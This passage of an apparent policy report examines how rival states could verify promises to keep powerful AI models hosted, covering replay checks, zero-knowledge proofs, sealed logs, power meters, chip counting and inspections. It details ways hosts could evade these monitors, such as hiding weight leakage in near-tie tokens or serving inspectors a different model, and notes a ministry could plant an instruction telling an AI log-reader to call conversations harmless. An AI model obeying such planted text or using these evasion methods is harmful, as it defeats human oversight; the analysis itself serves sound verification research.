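The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each of four models. The monitor caught a thief who could not see the seeds in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. A thief who knew the seeds was harder to catch because they could hide the theft in near-ties, such as "car" and "truck" above. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this thief in every stream when they leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers contain more large mismatches, it missed the thief in every stream, even at 0.03 bits per token.

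Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also report that the 2025 detector raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream. They had to choose the alarm rule themselves because the earlier paper did not have one. Their result is a good reason not to use the detector that way, but it does not overturn the limit on leakage.

At 0.03 bits per token, the thief would need nearly three years to send 1 TB of weights, assuming each token takes up four bytes of text and every answer from the 1,000 GB service carries part of the weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens each. Replay can therefore protect a host's weights much better than it can protect keys or passwords.

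### Statistical tests, proofs and sealed chips

An inspector who cannot get the host's records can use a black-box statistical test, which needs only an ordinary account. In one version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the inspector gets one answer to each prompt from the host and about 100 from a reference copy of the model, then ranks the host's answer among them. If the two models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If the host's answers cluster near the top or bottom, the host is probably using a different model. A similar comparison exposed the relays that swapped models.

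These tests measure a host's average behaviour towards the inspector. A host that recognizes the inspector's account can serve the declared model to that account and a different one to everyone else. The inspector also needs a reference copy of the declared model, which is easy to get if the weights are open and difficult if they are closed.

Zero-knowledge proofs let others check a model's answers without a copy of its weights. The host first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. To prove that the declared model produced a given answer, the host generates a file of numbers that it would have almost no chance of constructing otherwise. Anyone can check this file against the fingerprint, and the file reveals nothing about the weights.

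In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical. They cited an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would need 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. Newer systems can check a whole text at once and need far less computation.

Anthropic and its collaborators released one such tool, FlashProve, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

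Proving still takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model, which is far too much for every request. But an inspector could ask for proofs of a random sample. If the host proved one request in 10,000, its computing bill would rise by less than 1%.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system from MoonMath.ai that proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Solberg points out that FlashProve checks only one token per request by default and does not check random choices, whereas Sable checks the whole reply. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and a hosting agreement has least reason to cover those models.

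Both systems also require the host to serve customers a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because that is the version whose behaviour they prove. Hosts normally use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B preferred the same token 86.3% of the time. Anthropic has not announced that it will serve a whole-number version of Claude.

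*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove answers from ordinary commercial software, including the effect of hidden instructions. The main result took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so this approach needs much more development.

Some proofs need less computation, if inspectors will accept weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the host commits to all its intermediate results, then reveals those along a path through the model. The commitment took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof of Llama-2-7B. But the host must also reveal the weights along that path, a serious drawback for a closed model.

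A trusted execution environment relies on hardware instead. A sealed part of the chip holds a secret key and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, explains that users must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they manage the keys. These environments offer limited protection against physical attacks on the chip. They are also not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights can fill several terabytes of memory.

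Anthropic has also worked on this technology, and its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces tools to improve the security of its weights and its users' data. An honest host can use these tools against intruders. A Chinese inspector would be in a much weaker position, because one American company designed the leading chips and another would house them.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | What the inspector must trust |
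|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box statistical test | The host's answers to the inspector resemble the declared model's | Many requests and a reference copy | That the host treats the inspector like any other customer |
| Replay verification | The declared model very probably wrote the recorded answers | About a quarter of the original computing for each answer checked | The trusted machine and the choice of seeds |
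| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared model produced a given token or reply | 72 to 94 times the original computing | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Trusted execution environment | A chip ran the declared program | Suitable chips and secure enclosures | The chip's designer, its maker and whoever manages the keys |

Proofs come closest to removing the need for trust. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could use them to make sure a company serves only approved models. Showing that the company serves no other models is difficult, because a proof can establish where one answer came from, but the regulator has to know that the answer exists before asking for the proof. Anthropic also warns that FlashProve's paper, its formally checked protocol and its working code may not match exactly.

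### Sealing the log

A host can make it very hard to change its records unnoticed. At the end of each day, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all that day's records. If anyone edited the records later, they would no longer match the fingerprint, and the inspector would notice.

The inspector can check one record without seeing the whole log. The host computes a short code for each record, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this until only one code is left, which is the daily fingerprint. In a log of 100 million records, 27 intermediate codes, totaling less than a kilobyte, are enough to connect any record to the fingerprint.

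Suppose an inspector picks 1,000 records at random from a log in which 0.5% of the records are false, and can recognize any false record by examining it. The chance that all 1,000 sampled records are genuine is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the inspector has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false record.

Rarer falsehoods are much harder to find. If one record in 10,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, and the inspector would need about 30,000 records to raise the chance to 95%. If the host falsified only a ministry's 1,000 secret conversations in a log of 100 million records, one record in 100,000 would be false, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 1% chance of including any of them.

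The inspector may also miss some false records. Replay would expose a host that had only rewritten an answer. But the host could ask the declared model about cooking, then substitute that conversation for one about missile guidance. The substitute would pass replay because the model did write it. If the host gave each customer a signed receipt containing the code for their record, an honest customer could reveal the switch, but a ministry that was part of the deception would have no reason to.

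Sealing could work even where customers keep their own records. The host would seal the codes and the customer would keep the text, so neither could change a conversation later, but the customer might still refuse to produce it. The inspector would also have to choose the sample before the host deleted the text, which many services do within 30 days.

Sampling the log cannot find a request that was never logged. The inspector could confirm that all 100 million records are genuine and still know nothing about a second server that keeps no log.

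### Looking for use outside the log

Rinberg and colleagues assume that a secure log records every input, output and seed. That assumption is reasonable for a company defending itself against an intruder. In an agreement between states, the host is under suspicion, so the inspector needs evidence that the host does not produce.

A network tap, a device on a data centre's cables that copies or measures the data passing through, could supply some of the proof. Both states would have to inspect and approve the device. If the tap counts 1,010,000 outgoing answers and the log contains 1,000,000, the inspector knows that 10,000 are missing from the log. The tap could match particular answers with their records only if it read the traffic before the host encrypted it. It would also miss someone who used the model inside the building and carried the results out.

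Baker and colleagues consider taps on the connections between the chips. These could reveal whether the chips are doing only the work the host has declared, wherever the answers go. But nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably from the intercepted data, and the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

An inspector could use power meters to check whether the logged work accounts for all the electricity a data centre uses. Suppose the inspector estimates, from the logged requests and a few trusted reruns, that one day's declared work needed 200,000 chip-hours. If the meter readings suggest that the chips were busy for 230,000 chip-hours, the host would have to explain the other 30,000.

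This method finds large discrepancies much more easily than small ones. If the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 5% of the data centre's capacity, 12,000 chip-hours a day could go unnoticed. With eight chips per server and each server producing 1,000 tokens a second, that is enough to generate 5.4 billion tokens. A host would struggle to hide the training of a large new model in this margin, but a ministry could use it to ask a model millions of questions a day.

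Power readings do have the advantage of revealing little about the work itself. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report notes that this may make them more acceptable to states worried about commercial secrets. It also considers outside measurements more robust against a powerful state than statements signed by chips in that state's own data centres.

At the same workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed memory challenges. An inspector could send a chip enough random data to fill all the memory that its declared job does not use, then demand parts of it back at short notice. A chip secretly holding another model would have no room for the data and would fail the test. The check would not require replacing the chips already in a data centre.

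Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine several of these methods with whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, so that a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. They warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips for several months.

Running a copied model takes far less. The eight processors that can run DeepSeek v3 fit in one server, which draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a few ovens. If a ministry ran a copy of a hosted model on such a server in its basement, no tap or meter at a declared data centre would detect it. The inspector would most likely learn of it from someone who had seen it.

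## Could rival states check each other in practice?

A ministry with its own copy of a model would also escape most of the controls in Ansari's survey. Fifteen of his twenty methods use technology that providers already sell or run, but providers built that technology to deal with customers. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Why a state is harder to check than a customer

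Ansari sorts potential cheaters into twelve kinds by combining three levels of skill and resources with four roles: developing a model, running it for others, using it and fine-tuning it. He judges how well each of the 20 methods would work against each kind. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources. Against a state that runs the model, 17 are inadequate and three are partly effective.

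Usage counts, account checks, filters and off-switches all depend on the provider's platform, which a state can avoid by running the model on its own servers. There are three partial exceptions. The first is the sealed chip, or trusted execution environment. The second is a cryptographic signature on a model's reasoning and on its requests to use other software, which a state would struggle to forge, though it might get hold of the signing keys. The third is a rate limit, which Ansari credits because a state that wants to serve customers on a commercial scale still has to go through a platform. This seems generous when the concern is rival states, since a ministry with a private copy can do a lot of harm without any customers.

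Ansari made all the ratings himself. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods for readiness, agreed with him on five and differed by one step on the other two. Their agreement score is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but a single changed rating would move it by about 0.13. Nobody else rated how the methods would fare against each kind of cheat, and the finding about states is based on those ratings. Ansari also searched the providers' documents by keyword rather than reading them in full, and chose the more pessimistic rating whenever he was unsure. His evidence dates from May 2026, when none of the providers offered zero-knowledge proofs of their models' answers, and he expects the ratings will need updating as products change.

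The finding about states is probably right anyway, because it follows mainly from where the controls run. Any other rater would also have to accept that a state can buy its own servers.

Ansari picks five methods that suit an agreement between governments: sealed chips, signatures, reports of test results, records of which region served a request, and limits on where a model may run. Governments could set up a shared body to certify the results, which no country could do alone. But only the sealed chips and signatures are even partly effective against a state that runs the model, so a treaty built on all five would mostly coordinate states that already meant to comply.

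### Two fuller proposals

Other researchers assume that the state itself might break the rules. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and think that each, once fully built, could show on its own whether a state was complying.

| Layer | What it requires | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that record their own activity and resist tampering | Some features are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
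| Network taps between chips | Devices that both states have vetted, and a way to interpret the traffic | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors in each data centre and small trusted clusters to rerun work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Rewards and protection for staff who report violations | Ready to set up |
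| Interviews | Access to the people who build and run the models | Precedents exist, and no new technology is needed |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | States already do this |

The layers that rely on people are ready soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. The layers that rely on equipment could eventually be less prone to error. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed when it was published.

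The other proposal is closer to a promise to host models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. To monitor all use of a model, they suggest keeping its weights in the data centre where the developer trained it, or in a few others, and watching those buildings closely. If nobody can take the weights out, inspectors know everywhere the model can be used.

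They rate this as moderately feasible and estimate it would take one to five years to develop. The security would have to stop the country that owns the data centre as well as foreign thieves, so both countries might need to help design it and keep checking it. The host would also have to serve all its customers from a few buildings. Anthropic, which sells Fable 5 directly and through two cloud companies, would probably find this expensive.

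Monitoring also has to begin before a model is trained. If a developer finished a model in March and inspectors arrived in June, someone could have copied the weights in April. An agreement could therefore offer good evidence only about models trained after inspections began, and the inspectors' assurances would not mean much until existing models became obsolete.

Scher and Thiergart also mention a more speculative arrangement, in which one layer of a model always runs at a monitored central site and the rest can run anywhere. A stolen copy without that layer would be useless unless the thief could rebuild the layer. Since developers routinely retrain parts of models, a state with good engineers might well be able to do so.

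Most of the methods in their report need years of research, but they think a government that prioritized the work could have basic versions within months and sturdier ones within a few years. In the meantime, they argue, physical access can often make up for immature technology. An inspector who can walk into a building and count its chips has less need for chips that report their own location. But rivals are usually reluctant to let each other's inspectors into such buildings.

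### An inspection between two rivals

Suppose the United States and China have each promised to keep their most dangerous models hosted, and Chinese inspectors are about to check an American company.

First, the US declares which models the agreement covers, where the company keeps their weights, which altered versions exist and how many copies the armed forces have exempted. Each entry reveals something sensitive. The list of sites would help a saboteur, and the number of military copies would interest Chinese military planners.

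The US could seal the declaration instead. It would add a long random number to each entry, compute a fingerprint of the result and give China only the fingerprints. When the inspectors asked about a site, the US would reveal that entry and its random number, and the inspectors would check them against the fingerprint. The US could not change an entry after sealing it, and the random number would stop China from guessing the entry from its fingerprint. But sealing the list would not make it harder for the US to leave a site out.

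The next step is a site visit. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start at once with simple methods, such as counting the chips in a declared data centre and installing cameras to check that they stay there. The company will fear that the inspectors want to steal its weights or study its other customers' machines. Housing AI in separate buildings, away from ordinary computing and military bases, would reduce what inspectors could see by accident. Scher and Thiergart think countries could arrange this within one or two years.

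Neither country will trust the other's equipment. A Chinese power meter might contain a listening device, and an American one might under-report. One solution is for China to bring ten identical meters, from which the US picks five at random to take apart and then installs one of the rest. If China tampered with one meter, it would risk a public scandal, because the Americans would have a 50% chance of dismantling that meter and only a 10% chance of installing it. This method does not protect against a fault in all ten meters that the American engineers fail to recognize.

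The same approach could produce the trusted computer that replay needs. Both countries would lock it in a sealed room, and it would report only whether the company's weights matched the declared fingerprint. Inspectors would never see the weights, although a rival state would hold one of the keys to the room.

The inspectors then pick 1,000 records from the company's sealed log, and the trusted computer replays them. Some will contain a hospital's questions about its patients or a law firm's notes on a merger. The computer can keep these secret by reporting only whether each answer passed. This lets the inspectors check which model wrote the answers, but somebody would have to read the conversations to check whether the company helped a forbidden customer or answered a forbidden question.

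Scher and Thiergart suggest having an AI system that both sides trust do the reading and report only its conclusion. They think this might take one to four years. They warn that such a system would have to be much better at resisting manipulation than models were when they wrote. A ministry that expected an AI to read its conversations could slip in an instruction to report them as harmless.

Neutral inspectors could read the records instead. They would come from countries that both governments accept and would tell China only whether they had found a violation. People are harder to fool with a hidden instruction, but easier to bribe or threaten. The inspectors would also need to understand advanced AI, and many people with that expertise have worked for American or Chinese companies.

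### When the two sides disagree

Suppose three of the 1,000 answers fail the replay test. The Americans say this is ordinary rounding error, and the Chinese suspect that the company is running a model it did not declare. If servers running the declared model fail once in every 1,000 answers on average, about 8% of their inspections will produce three or more failures. With monthly inspections, the two governments could expect this argument about once a year even if nobody cheated.

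Replaying another 10,000 answers would help the inspectors. About ten failures would support the American explanation, while about 30 would suggest that something is wrong. The cause might still be innocent, such as a software update that somebody forgot to declare. The inspectors would then want to see maintenance records and talk to the engineers.

The two governments should settle these numbers before the first visit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that, for rules on training AI, inspectors cannot know what counts as a breach unless the rules are clear. If the governments negotiated the limit after seeing three failures, each would argue for the number that suited it.

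Suppose one of the failed answers belongs to an American arms company, and the US refuses to let anyone read the record. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or as itself a breach of procedure. Without such a rule, a state could block any inspection that was going badly. But inspectors could also abuse the rule to manufacture a violation, by demanding records they know the other side cannot release.

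A compromise would allow each state a few refusals a year and count any more as breaches. A cheating state would use its refusals on the records that mattered most, so the allowance would have to be small. Alternatively, an independent investigator could read the disputed record. Ansari cites aviation, where accident investigators work for neither the airline nor its regulator. That separation is easier to arrange within a country than between two nuclear powers, since either could refuse to accept the investigator's findings.

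### What staff could reveal

An engineer who knows about a secret copy of a model can expose it without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and think countries could set them up in less than a year. They recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and offering whistleblowers asylum and a contact channel that their own government cannot monitor.

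The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person involved independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 30 people know about a secret data centre, there is a 45% chance that at least one will report it that year. If five people run a single server, the chance is only about 10%, and a government would presumably choose five people who were much less likely than average to report it.

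The law would also need to change. An American or Chinese engineer who told the other country's inspectors about a classified copy of a model would normally expect to go to prison. Each government would have to promise immunity to people it would otherwise regard as traitors, and many engineers would still not believe the promise, particularly if they had family at home.

Some reports will be false. A resentful employee might invent a violation, or a rival's intelligence agency might recruit someone to do it. An agreement should therefore treat a report as a reason to inspect a site, and require physical evidence before anyone makes an accusation. Interviews can help, because people who tell a false story separately may contradict each other, though they may also have rehearsed it.

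### Data centres that nobody declared

The inspections described so far cover only declared sites. A state could follow every rule at those sites and run another copy of the model somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and then check that they stay where their owners declared them. A missing chip would be a warning even if nobody knew where it had gone. Chips sold before the counting began would be much harder to track.

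Counting chips is far better at detecting large hidden operations than small ones. Suppose a country has five million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99.9% of them, which would be very hard to do. The other 5,000 could run 625 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. To rule out even one secret copy, the inspectors would have to account for all but seven of the five million chips.

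Baker and colleagues leave out such small operations, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The omission makes sense for an agreement about training large models, but is a serious gap in an agreement about hosting. Scher and Thiergart think restricting chips might stop people from running a model that needs more than about 64 of the most advanced chips, though it would be very difficult. They think preventing this is probably infeasible for a model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware.

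Intelligence agencies may find some hidden sites by looking for unexplained purchases of chips or cooling equipment, or by recruiting someone who works there. But a government that learns of a secret data centre from a spy may be unable to say how it knows, so the accused state can deny everything and other countries have no way to judge. Satellite pictures are easier to share, and Baker and colleagues list them as a useful supplement. A satellite might spot the cooling equipment at a warehouse full of chips, but it couldn't distinguish an office with a server from any other office.

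If inspectors cannot find every server, they have to make sure that hidden servers have no powerful model to run. The main attraction of keeping the weights in a few monitored buildings is that it could do this. But a single security failure at one of those buildings could undo the whole agreement, and inspectors might never learn of it.

Finding only the large sites would still be useful. A state could use one hidden server to help a small team of weapons designers, but it could not secretly run a million copies of a model to attack another country's computers. States could therefore present an agreement as a way to prevent attacks on that scale, while acknowledging that it would not stop a hidden server from helping weapons designers.

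### Nuclear inspectors and banks

People who write about AI agreements often look to nuclear safeguards, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent for governing dangerous technology through law, inspections and international institutions. The most useful lesson for hosting is to monitor the scarce input. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because a bomb requires one or the other, and chip tracking applies the same idea to AI.

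A state that diverts uranium has less of it at the declared site, so careful measurements can reveal the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing to measure. Ansari adds that arms control deals with a small number of large facilities, while AI use consists of a vast number of small transactions across many companies and customers.

He thinks financial monitoring is a closer match. Governments require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and over about thirty years they have extended this system to more than 200 countries and territories. An international body, the Financial Action Task Force, sets the standards, and its members evaluate each other. The system lets governments supervise an enormous number of transactions by making the companies that process them responsible for the checks. The US and China could similarly require hosts and payment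 companies to report suspected relays, and share what they learned.

Financial monitoring works partly because a payment usually involves two parties, often at different banks, so one bank's records can expose gaps in another's. When a ministry runs a model on its own server, no other company has a record of the conversations, so only the ministry could report them. Financial monitoring is therefore a good guide to checking customers but a poor one to checking governments.

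### An unequal bargain

American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own or their partners' servers, while several leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. If both countries promised to provide powerful models only through hosted access, American companies could mostly continue as they are, but those Chinese laboratories would have to stop publishing the weights of such models.

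The inspections would be unequal in the other direction. Nobody needs to enter a Chinese data centre to examine a model that anyone can download, but checking a hosted American model means admitting Chinese inspectors or their equipment to American sites. The tendency of Chinese open-weight models to trail the best American ones by some months makes this worse. Suppose the agreement covers any model above a set level of skill at designing viruses, and an American model reaches that level in January and a Chinese one in July. For six months, only American companies would have inspectors in their buildings. In July, China could leave the agreement, publish its model and keep whatever its inspectors had learned.

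China would also have complaints, because a promise to host a model does not oblige the host to serve Chinese customers. Anthropic currently excludes Chinese companies, and the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can cut off foreigners. If China stopped publishing its best models, other countries would depend more on American hosts that can turn them away.

Open models are also part of China's diplomacy. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, partly as an alternative to expensive Western systems. He has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He could hardly sign a broad ban on publishing weights without abandoning this position.

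The US could offer something in return, such as more chips or guaranteed access for Chinese hospitals and universities. An offer of more chips looks unlikely for now. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

A narrower agreement seems more promising. Both governments could promise to withhold only models that would greatly help someone make a biological weapon, and remain free to publish everything else. Both have reason to fear terrorists with such a weapon, and China could keep most of its open models.

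Part of this promise would also be easy to check. If a laboratory published a model's weights, other countries could download the model and test it for the forbidden skill without sending inspectors into any data centre. Inspectors would still have trouble detecting a state that secretly gave the weights to an ally or kept an unlogged copy for itself.

### What the governments have agreed so far

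US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, President Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Superintelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

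On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The two countries had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff quoted him as adding that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account of Xi's position, reporting his view that the two countries should work together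 to keep AI under human control.

As officials have described them, none of these commitments covers hosting. They do not restrict who may hold a model's weights, require either country to keep usage records, or let inspectors into a data centre. The military commitment would also be extremely hard to check, because an outsider who saw a missile launch could not tell whether a person had made the decision or only approved a computer's recommendation.

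Outside auditors and evaluators could check some of what a hosting agreement needs, such as whether a company logs its employees' use of a model. Ansari judges that companies regulating themselves cannot provide the independent authority that sealed chips and cryptographic proofs require, though he accepts that accredited laboratories or independent auditors might. But China would still see an auditor as American if an American company paid it or the American government appointed it, and would want to choose some of the auditors or repeat their tests.

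The politics are difficult. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran reports. But the two presidents seem to want to keep talking. They were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

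Governments could use the incident channel for problems with hosted models without needing a new treaty. If someone stole the weights of a model that could help design a virus, the host's government could warn the other side through the channel while there was still time to tighten checks on DNA orders. But the host's government would also have to admit that security had failed, possibly to the government that stole the weights.
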